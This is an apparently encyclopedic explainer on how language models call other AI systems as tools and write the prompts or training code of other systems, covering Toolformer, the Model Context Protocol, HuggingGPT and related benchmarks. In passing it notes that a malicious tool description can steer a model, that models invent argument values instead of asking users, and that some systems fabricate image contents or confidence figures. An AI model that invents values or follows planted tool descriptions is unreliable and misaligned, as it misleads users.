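# Language models that use other AI systems as tools, and models that write the programs of other AI systems

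## What it means for a language model to use or build another AI system

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and developers connect them to other AI systems in two ways. First, the model can call another system during a task. For example, it can send a recording to a speech-recognition model and continue working with the transcript. Second, it can write the material that determines how another system behaves, such as the instructions a second language model reads, the software around that model, or the code that trains a new one. A call normally changes neither system, but a system that a language model has written or trained can keep running long after the task is over, along with any mistakes it contains.

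*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a program that turns inputs into outputs, often after learning to do so from data. It defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. By these definitions, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT, which puts several models behind a chat window with web access, is a system.

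### What a language model does, and how developers make one

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. All the text the model takes into account, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents and the model's own output so far, has to fit in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can process at once. The model keeps nothing between runs. It can seem to remember a long conversation because software sends the record back each time.

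The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science written for policymakers, describes the stages in which developers make a language model. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model. When it makes a wrong prediction, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, a base model may write an answer or more questions, because both are likely continuations.

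Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant. In one part of it, developers continue the same training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to requests. In another part, reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right text. The model produces an output, the output is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code gives the correct result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits training on human preferences with turning capable but unhelpful base models into assistants, and later reinforcement learning with teaching models to work through problems in steps and check their own work.

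### One tool call, step by step

A language model only outputs text, so it cannot open an audio file. The ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, does that. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

In an invented example, a user uploads a recording of a council meeting and asks how much the council spent on a footbridge. The scaffold has already placed a tool description in the model's context window. The tool is named `transcribe_audio`, turns recorded speech into text, and takes a file name and a language. The model then produces a request to use the tool instead of an answer.

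```
{"id": "call_01",
 "name": "transcribe_audio",
 "input": {"file": "council_meeting.mp3", "language": "en"}}
```

The scaffold detects the fixed format and extracts the name and the inputs. It fetches the file and runs the speech-recognition model on it. That model is a separate program, which may run on another company's computers. In this example, it receives the audio and the language setting but not the user's question. The scaffold adds the model's output to the record, with the identifier that links the result to the call.

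```
{"call_id": "call_01",
 "output": "The council approved fifteen thousand pounds for the footbridge."}
```

The scaffold then runs the language model again on the tool description, the question, the call and the result. The model writes that the council approved £15,000 or, if it needs something else, writes another call, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, describes the same cycle. Tool descriptions also take up room in the context window, and OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20 tools.

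Suppose the speaker at the meeting said "fifty thousand" and the tool misheard the number. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a flag that marks a result as an error, which a scaffold can set when the file is missing or the program crashes. A misheard number doesn't trigger the flag, so the wrong figure enters the context window in the same form as the right one would have.

A language model in a scaffold is an agent if it chooses its own next steps towards a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a stricter definition, which requires an agent to make plans, adapt over several steps with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by delegating tasks to other agents. A subagent is a separate model run to which an agent delegates part of a task.

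### Calling and building

The difference between the two kinds of connection becomes exact in the notation of Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of agents that modify themselves. They write an agent as a pair,

$$A = (\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (p, m, \mathcal{T}, g),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold. The scaffold consists of the prompts or standing instructions $p$, the memory $m$, the tools $\mathcal{T}$ and the control logic $g$, which covers matters such as scheduling and safety limits. Separate from all this is $X$, the passing state of the task in hand, such as intermediate plans and the results that have come back so far. The agent's next action depends on the weights, the scaffold and $X$ together, but only the first two persist when the task ends.

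A plain tool call changes $X$. The footbridge transcript stays in the context window until the scaffold clears it, and the speech recogniser is unchanged. Building makes a lasting change to $\theta$ or $\Sigma$. Ren and colleagues describe an agent that alters its own configuration, but their notation also works when one system writes the change and another receives it. One can tell a call from building by clearing the context and starting a new task. If any of the AI systems involved now has different weights or a different scaffold, the model built something; otherwise it made a call.

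Changing only the scaffold can change much of what the system does, because the scaffold determines what the model reads and which actions it can take. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes the related argument that a bare model's answers to questions about hypothetical situations are weak evidence of how an agent built on that model will act, since the scaffold gives the model longer and more complex inputs and mediates between its output and the world. According to Ren and colleagues, scaffold changes are usually quick, easy to reverse and open to inspection, while weight changes cost more, take longer and affect the model's behaviour broadly.

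### Origins, 2021 to 2022

Both techniques took shape within about fifteen months, and the scores from that time are no guide to current models. On the building side, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, presented Codex, a GPT model further trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code. It solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. Each problem required only a single function, which is much simpler than code that trains a model. On the calling side, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. A model with only pre-training could not use the browser because it had not learned the format of a valid command, so they collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Human judges preferred the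 best model's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022), in *MRKL Systems*, put a router in front of a set of modules that included both neural networks and ordinary programs such as a calculator. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, used no extra training in their main experiments. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt, and the model alternated between written reasoning, an action, and the observation that came back. Toolformer followed in 2023 with a model that learned from its own trial calls, and the Model Context Protocol has since given developers a standard way to connect tools.

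### How an AI system differs from a calculator

Early systems used tools that never err in this way, as people did long before they used language models. In experiments by Karpas and colleagues, a language model reads a question such as "How much is 58 plus 12", extracts the two numbers and the operation, and passes them to a calculator. The calculator does its part correctly, so any wrong answer must come from extracting the inputs or passing them on. After training only on one-digit sums, this combination scored 100% on additions of up to nine digits. GPT-3 on its own scored 80% on three-digit additions and 9% on five-digit ones.

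Replacing the calculator with a learned system adds a second source of error, inside the tool. A speech recogniser, for example, learns how to turn sound into words through training instead of following rules that someone wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current general-purpose systems as jagged, able to excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks, and notes that they still give false information at times. Often nothing in the output shows that it is wrong. Some systems attach a confidence score, but the score can be a product of the same training and can be high for a wrong answer. Anthropic explains that the calling model receives the tool's description and output but never its code, so a calculator and a neural network can look the same to it.

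A learned system can also respond differently to two requests that mean the same. In the calculator experiments, the handover was itself done by a learned model. A version trained on numbers in digits scored 100% on digits but 15.6% when the same kind of sum came in words ("twenty seven plus thirteen"). A version trained on words scored 98.7% on digits, an asymmetry that seems hard to predict without running the test. The evidence on prompts is disputed. Yao and colleagues reported that their method, ReAct, was robust to the choice of examples in the prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that even using synonyms in the examples affected the results, and that the method succeeded mostly because the examples closely resembled the task. The models in these experiments are old, and the size of the effect may differ in those of 2026.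 The cause is more general, since training on examples does not by itself guarantee the same output for every phrasing of a request.

Ordinary software also has bugs, but a programmer who finds one in a calculator can point to the faulty line, change it and work out what the change does. The developer of a speech recogniser that transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen" has to collect more recordings, train it again and test whether the error is less common.

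### Three cases

A model sends a photograph to an image classifier, gets back "house finch, 0.91" and writes a caption. This is a call, because neither system remains changed once the context is cleared. If the model also saves a routine that will send every future photograph through the classifier, it has built a small part of its own scaffold, though the classifier is still only a tool. Ren and colleagues call a retained routine like this a skill and count acquiring one as an update to the agent's own configuration.

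**A model writes a prompt for a copy of itself.** This case is harder to classify. The copy has the same weights, but a different prompt makes it a different system, because $p$ is part of $\Sigma$. If the scaffold uses the prompt for only one run, the prompt is best understood as the input to a call. If the scaffold stores the prompt and loads it at the start of every later task, the model has built a system. The same text can serve either role, depending on what the surrounding software does with it. The distinction is also blurry for safety purposes, because even a prompt used for a single run steers everything the copy does in that run, and a careless instruction does damage whether or not the prompt is stored.

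**A model writes a training script.** The script chooses the data, sets the rule for scoring the new model's outputs if training uses reinforcement learning, and runs the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The language model runs the script through an ordinary call to a tool that executes code. Calling a tool and building a system therefore overlap here, because the call produces a trained model that remains after the script ends. A person can read the script line by line, as they could read a prompt, but neither the person nor the language model wrote the weights, so learning how the new system behaves is largely a matter of testing it.

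Precautions that suit calling another AI system do not cover writing the program that trains one. Chen and colleagues ran even Codex's short functions in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because generated programs are often incorrect and can harm the machine that runs them. A sandbox contains a training script while it runs, but it does not protect against a flaw in the resulting weights once someone copies them out and uses the new model.

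## How a language model calls a tool and learns to follow its description

Pre-training alone does not teach a model to write requests that a scaffold can execute. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), describes three ways to add this skill. Developers can put instructions and examples in the prompt, continue training the model on records of tool calls (fine-tuning), or use reinforcement learning to let it practise on tasks that need tools. Hu, Zhong and colleagues expect working products to combine all three.

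Prompting is the quickest way to get a model to use a tool, because the weights don't change and a developer can add a tool by editing text. ReAct did this with a handful of worked examples. But the examples take up room in the context window on every run, and Hu and colleagues describe long sequences of prompted calls as slow and brittle. Fine-tuning moves the skill into the weights, but it requires records of tool use. People produced these by hand for WebGPT, and Toolformer showed that a model could produce its own.

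### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion weights, to five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, and two other language models, one that answered questions and one that translated. They looked through a large collection of ordinary web text for places where a tool would have helped, inserted calls there, and trained GPT-J on the altered text. A call counted as helpful if its result made the following words easier for the model to predict.

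For example, the web text might contain the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 1987, after 55 years." The algorithm processes it in four steps.

1. It samples possible calls. The model reads a prompt with a few examples of text that contains calls, followed by the sentence. At each position it assigns some probability to starting a call. The algorithm keeps the positions where this probability exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum number, and the model writes several candidate calls for each. Just before "55" it might write `Calculator(1987 - 1932)`.
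2. It executes every candidate. The calculator returns 55.
3. It filters the candidates by the rule below and discards those that did not help.
4. It inserts the surviving calls and their results into the original text and fine-tunes the model on it.

The filter uses the model's loss, which is high when the model gave low probability to the words that actually came next. For a call $c_i$ at position $i$ with result $r_i$, Schick and colleagues define

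$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i}\,\log p_M(x_j \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{1:j-1}),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the text, $p_M$ is the probability the model assigns, and $\mathbf{z}$ is extra text placed in front. The weights $w$ shrink with distance and reach zero after five tokens, so a result has to help almost immediately. With $e(c_i, r_i)$ for the call written out with its result and $\varepsilon$ for empty text, the algorithm keeps the call only if

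$$\min\big(L_i(\varepsilon),\; L_i(e(c_i,\varepsilon))\big) - L_i(e(c_i,r_i)) \;\ge\; \tau_f .$$

Suppose the loss on "55 years" is 2.3 with no call, 2.4 with the call but no result, and 1.1 with the call and its result. The smaller of the first two losses exceeds the third by 2.3 − 1.1 = 1.2. This is above the threshold $\tau_f$ of 1.0, so the call stays. A drop of 1.2 means the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the next few tokens, taken with those weights, rose by a factor of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3.

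The algorithm measures the loss without a result to catch calls that give the answer away. If the model had asked the question-answering tool "Which bridge was open for 55 years?", the question alone would make "55" easy to predict. The losses might then be 2.3 with no call, 1.2 with the call but no result, and 1.1 with the call and its result. The result lowers the loss by only 0.1, so the algorithm drops the call.

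After fine-tuning, the model writes tool calls within its own text. When it writes the arrow that introduces a result, software pauses it, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets it continue.

The filter scores a call by how much it helps the model predict the text that follows, which is not quite the same as how useful the call is. On a web page that advertised a "fast train to success", the model searched Wikipedia for the phrase and got back the chart history of a rock single, yet the call scored 0.92. The method was also inefficient, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents, and only 994 when the filter's threshold was 1.0.

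Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with plain GPT-J and with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, about 25 times as many as GPT-J. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on one of three test sets.

| Task | GPT-J | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing factual statements | 17.8, 4.9, 31.9 | 33.8, 11.5, 53.5 | 26.8, 7.0, 39.8 |
| Mathematical word problems | 7.5, 5.2, 9.9 | 40.4, 29.4, 44.0 | 14.0, 10.0, 19.8 |
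| General questions | 18.5, 12.8, 43.9 | 26.3, 17.7, 48.8 | 29.0, 22.6, 65.9 |

Toolformer scored lower than GPT-3 on general questions, where it relied on a simple search engine and could not rephrase a query that returned nothing useful. Its wins also depended partly on a rule in the software, which started a call whenever the opening marker was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. On the last of the factual sets, the model called a tool in 98.1% of cases with this rule and 40.3% without it, and its score fell from 53.5% to 47.8% when the rule was removed. Toolformer made at most one call per question, and it never learned to feed one tool's output into another.

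The researchers repeated the experiment on smaller models and found that the benefit appeared at about 775 million weights. Below that size, tools made little difference, except for Wikipedia search. These figures, like the scores from 2021 and 2022, are now out of date.

### From recorded calls to rewards

Later projects had stronger models write the training records. Hu and colleagues credit ToolLLM with scaling such training to thousands of real APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. Real APIs change after training ends, a problem that Toolformer's five tools did not raise. Gorilla dealt with this by combining fine-tuning with retrieval. When a request arrives, software looks up the current documentation and gives it to the model, which has been trained to use such documentation. The model then depends less on what it memorised about each tool.

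A model trained only to imitate good records gets little practice in recovering from a failed call or deciding that no call is needed. Reinforcement learning lets it practise both, because the model attempts whole tasks with working tools and its score depends on the outcome. According to Hu and colleagues, ReTool used reinforcement learning to teach a model when its own knowledge was enough, and Search-R1 produced more effective searching than imitation did.

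If an agent is scored only on its final answer and gets it right after six tool calls, two of them pointless, all six receive the same credit. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) adds a training term to reduce wasted calls by agents that work with both images and text. With the term, 1.0% of calls were redundant, compared with 13.5% without it. In a sample of judged attempts, 78.8% of the resulting model's calls were both necessary and used, compared with 69.0% for a comparable model.

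### Operating an unfamiliar tool

Developers today usually connect a new tool without training a model. The scaffold gives the model the tool's name, its description and an input schema, which is a formal list of the inputs that states their types and marks which ones are required. For the speech recogniser in the footbridge example, the schema might look like this:

```
{"name": "transcribe_audio",
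 "description": "Turns recorded speech into text.",
 "input_schema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "file": {"type": "string"},
     "language": {"type": "string", "enum": ["en", "fr", "de"]}},
   "required": ["file"]}}
```

The model doesn't need to have learned anything about `transcribe_audio` in training. Post-training has shown it many descriptions of other tools followed by calls that fit them, so a fitting call is also the likely continuation after a new description. The name and description mostly affect whether the model calls the tool, and the schema affects what it writes in the call. The model has little other information about the tool, so a vague description leads to poor calls, and a malicious one can steer the model.

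A schema can also be correct but omit information the model needs to call the tool. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of a support-ticket tool with a due date of type "string". Both "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" are valid strings, but the tool may accept only one. Anthropic's solution is to add a few sample calls to the tool's definition. In its internal tests, this raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%, though the company gives few details of the tests.

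Software can also enforce the schema while the model writes, which is called constrained output. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Schick and colleagues used a crude form of this when they disabled Toolformer's calls by setting the probability of the opening marker to zero. In the example above, once the model has begun to fill in `language`, only "en", "fr" and "de" are possible. The program that receives the call will always be able to read it. But if the recording is in Welsh, the model can only name a wrong language, and checking the call against the schema won't reveal the error.

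Some evidence suggests that a cleaner format does not improve a model's decisions. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) looked at results from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test. On tasks that needed several functions, models in a dedicated function-calling mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models given an ordinary prompt. A function-calling mode may not use constrained output, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

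### The Model Context Protocol

If ten applications each need the same ten tools and every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write a hundred connectors. With a shared format, each application and each tool needs only one. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to provide such a format (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

hed0rah's programmer's cheat sheet, *Model Context Protocol*, describes three roles. The host is the application that manages the language model's context, such as a chat program or a code editor. Inside the host, a client maintains the connection to one server, which is the program that provides the tools.

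1. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the names, descriptions and input schemas of its tools.
2. The host places these in the model's context window.
3. The model writes a call. The host passes it to the client, which sends the server a `tools/call` request.
4. The server runs the tool and returns a result or an error, which the host adds to the context.

For the footbridge recording, the client's request would look like this, apart from some details about the client itself.

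```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "transcribe_audio",
            "arguments": {"file": "council_meeting.mp3",
                          "language": "en"}}}
```

The language model and the speech recogniser never exchange messages directly. Either could be replaced without changing the other, as long as the description stays accurate.

The project's announcement of its July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports nearly half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. The new version drops the opening handshake and the session that used to tie a client to one copy of a server. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy can answer. When a tool has to keep track of something between calls, such as a half-finished document, the server can issue an identifier, which the model must copy correctly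 into the arguments of its next call. The maintainers found that this worked better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another.

A server that needs a confirmation or a missing detail can now reply to a call by asking for the input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The maintainers are phasing out sampling, a feature that reverses the usual direction of the call by letting a server request text from the host's language model.

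### Large catalogues and calls written as code

When tools are easy to connect, their definitions quickly fill the context window. In one example from Anthropic, the definitions of 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked anything, and Anthropic reports that it has seen definitions take up 134,000 in its own work. These tokens cost money, and *工具搜索工具*, Anthropic's Chinese-language guide to tool search, warns that Claude also gets markedly worse at choosing tools once more than 30 to 50 are available.

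Tool search keeps most definitions out of the context. The model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few others that it uses constantly. To work with GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, it searches for "github". The software compares the query with the names and descriptions of tools and their inputs, then loads the full definitions of the three to five best matches. In one set-up with more than 50 tools, this cut the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests with large catalogues, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 may have gained less because better models are better at handling many definitions at once, but it also had less room to improve. Searching adds a step, and it may miss a tool with a poor description.

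Tool results can also take up much of the context. Anthropic gives the example of finding which members of a team exceeded their travel budget. For a team of 20, a model that makes calls one at a time requests 20 expense lists, reads more than 2,000 items and adds them up itself. It can instead write a short program that makes the calls.

```
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
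    total = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    budget = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])
    if total > budget["travel_limit"]:
        print(person["name"], total)
```

The program runs in a sandbox. Whenever it reaches a tool call, it pauses, the scaffold runs the tool, and the result goes to the program instead of the model. Only what the program prints enters the model's context window. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose modestly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal search test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a public test of general assistants.

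The model cannot question results it does not read. If it went through expense items one by one, it might notice a hotel bill of £90,000, but the program just adds the bill to the total. Anthropic therefore advises against this method when the model should reason about all the intermediate results. The advice is particularly relevant when the tool is another AI system, because such a system's mistakes rarely trigger an error flag.

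### What the benchmarks measure

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe the most widely used test of tool calls. It covers single calls, several calls at once, calls in different programming languages, and requests for which the model should call nothing. Running thousands of real functions for every model would be slow and unreliable, so for much of the test the software checks the call without running it. The software parses the call into a syntax tree, a representation of its structure, and compares the parts with an accepted answer. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which uses the benchmark, explains that this method tolerates differences in formatting and in the order of arguments but is strict about types. For example, the text "5" fails if the accepted answer is the number 5.

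A high score of this kind shows that a model can turn a clear request into a correct call, but not that it can finish a job, which the benchmark tests with separate multi-step tasks. Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory, decisions that depend on earlier results, and long tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues made a similar distinction in July 2026.

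*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests whole jobs. According to Scale Labs, it has 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers with 220 tools. The prompts avoid naming the tools, so the model must work out which three to six calls to make. It is scored on whether its final answer contains the required facts. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3% of the tasks. By June 20, CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026) listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at 83.6%, Claude Fable 5 at 83.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 82.2%, so even the leaders failed about one task in six. The order of the top two means little, because Google's figure comes from its own scaffold and the Claude figures come from Anthropic's. Some of the rise since February may come from better scaffolds.

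### The errors that remain

Choosing the wrong tool is probably the most stubborn error. It was the largest remaining type of waste for every model that *Making Every Tool Call Count* examined. In *ToolWeaver* (2026), which tests a method for very large tool catalogues, it made up 71% of failures in the simplest scenario and 95% in the hardest. These percentages make the models look better at filling in arguments than they are, because the analysis records only the first error in each attempt, and a model that picks the wrong tool isn't tested on the arguments of the right one. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found a trade-off between refusing tasks and choosing the wrong tool. Grok-4 refused 3.72% of the time and chose the wrong tool in 24.07% of cases, while Gemini-2.0-Thinking refused 24.56% of the time and chose wrongly in 8.02%.

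A model can call a tool with arguments that are wrong, missing or invented. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most of the models it tested regularly supplied wrong values or values of the wrong type. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which uses unfamiliar tools, GPT-5 left out a required input 8.7 times per task at one of the middle difficulty levels. Models also tend to invent a plausible value when the user hasn't supplied one, instead of asking for it, according to a study that Albayaydh and colleagues summarise. Constrained output can prevent wrong types and omissions, but it can't detect an invented value of the right type.

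Whether a call is needless depends on the model, since one model may reliably do a sum that another gets wrong. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore compared each model's calls with what that model could do without tools. On arithmetic, between 26.5% and 54.0% of decisions were wrong, depending on the model, because the model either made a needless call or failed to make a necessary one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, mostly made needless calls, which occurred in 38.2% of cases. Other models called tools too often in some subjects and too rarely in others, so a general instruction to use tools more, or less, would not have fixed their errors.

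Finally, a model may ignore a result it receives. *Making Every Tool Call Count* treats this as a separate error, but it puts each wasted call in only one category, and "unused" has the lowest priority. A repeated call whose result the model also ignored counts only as repeated, so the true number of ignored results is probably higher than the reported one. The categories do not cover the opposite case, in which a model accepts a wrong result. A model that calls the right speech recogniser, passes it the right file and repeats its mistaken "fifteen thousand" has made no error in calling the tool.

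## Specialised AI models as tools

A specialised model is trained to do one thing, such as recognise speech, draw boxes around the objects in a photograph, estimate how far away each part of a scene is, or predict the shape of a protein. In 2022 and 2023, when most language models could only read text, several research groups tried to give them abilities like these by letting them call specialised models.

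In *Visual ChatGPT*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023) connected ChatGPT, which could not see images, to 22 vision models. They gave every image a unique file name, and ChatGPT referred to images only by these names. When a vision model altered an image, the software named the new file after the operation, the image it came from and the original upload, so ChatGPT could trace the image's history from its name. ChatGPT sometimes made up file names or the contents of images. To discourage this, Wu and colleagues added a reminder to each request that ChatGPT must use tools to observe images rather than imagine them.

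### HuggingGPT's four stages

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) let the language model choose from a much larger and changing collection of models by connecting it to Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models with written descriptions. The system covered 24 types of task involving text, images, sound and video. One sample request is "read the image example.jpg for me", where the image shows an invoice number.

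In the planning stage, the language model receives the request, the list of task types and a few worked examples. It writes the whole plan at once:

```
[{"task": "image-to-text", "id": 0,
  "args": {"image": "example.jpg"}, "dep": [-1]},
 {"task": "text-to-speech", "id": 1,
  "args": {"text": "<resource>-0"}, "dep": [0]}]
```

Each task has a type, an identifier, arguments (its inputs) and dependencies (the tasks that have to finish first). A dependency of -1 means the task doesn't depend on any others. The language model treated "read" as "read aloud", so it added a speech task. The contents of the invoice weren't available yet, so the model used the placeholder `<resource>-0`, which stands for the output of task 0.

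The next stage is model selection. Hugging Face has too many models to describe in one context window, so the software keeps those of the right type, ranks them by downloads and shows the language model only the top few. Shen and colleagues treat downloads as a rough sign of quality, but a better model with few downloads may never be shown to the language model. For the first task, the language model picked a model trained to read printed text. The choice mattered because "image-to-text" also covers captioning models, one of which HuggingGPT used for other requests. Here a caption might have described a sheet of paper and left out the number.

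In the execution stage, the software runs the reading model, which returns "INVOICE NO: 18301/102/T0305". The software then replaces the placeholder with this text and runs the speech model, which produces an audio file. Tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time.

In the response stage, the language model receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their results, and writes an answer that gives the text and the location of the audio. It does not process the invoice or the recording itself, so it would repeat a misread digit just as it would repeat the misheard footbridge figure.

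Specialist models can also contradict each other. When a user asked HuggingGPT what an animal in a picture was doing, an image classifier gave "tiger" a score of 0.89, while a captioning model described a striped zebra lying on a rock. A third model, which answered questions about images, scored "sitting" (0.83) above "laying down" (0.74). HuggingGPT replied that the animal was a tiger lying down and gave its confidence that the animal was lying down as 77.8%, a number that does not appear in the results.

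### How well it planned

Shen and colleagues tested the planning stage by comparing the task types in each plan with those in a reference plan, ignoring the arguments. A request could need a single task, a sequence of tasks, or a graph of tasks that branch and join. GPT-4 wrote the reference plans for 3,497 requests, and people wrote them for 46 complex ones.

| Kind of request | Example | GPT-3.5, assessed by GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, against people's plans | GPT-4, against people's plans |
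|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Show a funny picture of a cat | 52.6% correct | not tested | not tested |
| Sequential | Replace the cat in a picture with a dog | F1 of 51.9 | 18.2% correct | 41.4% correct |
| Graph | Find which of two pictures is more like a third | 50.5% correct | 20.8% correct | 58.3% correct |

F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a plan includes wrong tasks or leaves out right ones. For the graph requests in the third column, GPT-4 judged whether each plan would work, so those figures partly measure how far GPT-3.5 agreed with GPT-4, which often disagreed with people. The comparisons with people are more trustworthy, but they use so few requests that one plan changes a score by more than four points.

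A plan can also differ from a person's and still work. Three human experts judged that HuggingGPT with GPT-3.5 had satisfied 63.1% of a separate set of 130 requests. Although 91.2% of its plans could run, the experts considered only 78.5% of them a sensible way to meet the request. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a 2026 model would plan.

### Writing a program instead of a plan

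HuggingGPT plans every task before running any specialist model, and its plan format cannot make a later task depend on an earlier one's result, as a program can. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) showed GPT-3 examples of instructions paired with short programs, then had it write a program for a new instruction. Each line called one of 20 modules, which included vision models, ordinary image-editing functions and GPT-3 itself as a source of facts.

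One question was whether a small truck was to the left or right of some people wearing helmets. The program locates the people, crops the picture to the area on their left, and asks a vision model whether that area contains a small truck, which is an easier question than the original. On a set of questions of this kind, the programs were right 50.5% of the time when the answer was chosen by a vote over five runs, compared with 47.8% for the vision model alone. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%, barely better than the vision model alone.

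Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had the language model Codex write ordinary Python, with its loops, conditions and arithmetic. Codex received a description of the available functions but did not see the image. Asked how many muffins each child in a photograph could have for it to be fair, it wrote a program that worked roughly like this:

```
def answer(photo):
    muffins = photo.find("muffin")
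    children = photo.find("kid")
    return len(muffins) // len(children)
```

Each `find` call runs an object detector. The detector found eight muffins and two children, so the answer was four. If it had missed a muffin, the answer would have been three, because `//` divides and drops the remainder. A person couldn't have spotted the mistake from the answer alone, but could have found it by printing the two counts.

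Gupta and Kembhavi used this advantage to trace errors in about 100 attempts at each kind of task. For questions about single images, faulty programs were the leading cause of error, affecting 16% of attempts. For statements about pairs of images, the vision model was the main weakness, and they estimated that a better one could improve performance by up to 24%.

Both systems did better than the models they called but worse than models trained for the task. ViperGPT found the object that a phrase described in 72.0% of cases, compared with 55.0% for the detector it used and 94.0% for the best trained model in the comparison. Gupta and Kembhavi's programs judged 62.4% of the statements about image pairs correctly, while a model trained on such pairs judged 76.3% correctly. Surís and colleagues stressed that ViperGPT needed no further training, but *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual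 Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024) found that its performance depended heavily on examples that people had written into its prompt for each dataset.

### Searching a graph of tools

*ControlLLM* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph built in advance, so the language model no longer has to invent the order of the tool calls. The graph has one kind of node for tools and another for types of data, such as image, mask or video. Each data type links to every tool that accepts it, and each tool links to the type it returns. To replace a cat with a dog, for example, a path could run from the image to a tool that outlines the cat, then to the resulting mask, an editing tool and finally a new image. A path can't send an audio file to a tool that only takes images, because the graph has no such link.

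The language model first splits the request into subtasks and identifies the input and required output of each. An algorithm then searches for paths from input to output, while the language model scores the tools so that the search can skip irrelevant ones. Following only the best-scoring tool at each step solved 49% of the test requests and visited about four tools on average. Following every tool that scored above a threshold solved 93% and visited about 236. An exhaustive search solved 97% but visited more than 3,400.

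Liu and colleagues also ran HuggingGPT on their test, where it solved 59% of all requests and 33% of the hardest, which need more than three tools. ControlLLM solved 93% and 81%. The graph explains only part of this difference, because this version of ControlLLM also used a small language model that Liu and colleagues had trained to split up requests. When ChatGPT split up the requests instead, ControlLLM solved 64% of all requests and 43% of the hardest. The test has only about 100 requests, which Liu and colleagues wrote themselves, and it counts a solution as correct if it uses the right tools with the right inputs, even when a tool then returns a wrong result.

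### General models that can see

The language models in these systems could not process images. Leading models now take in images directly, and some also take in speech, so a user might give one of those the footbridge recording without a separate speech recogniser. The most detailed comparisons between leading models and specialised ones concern vision.

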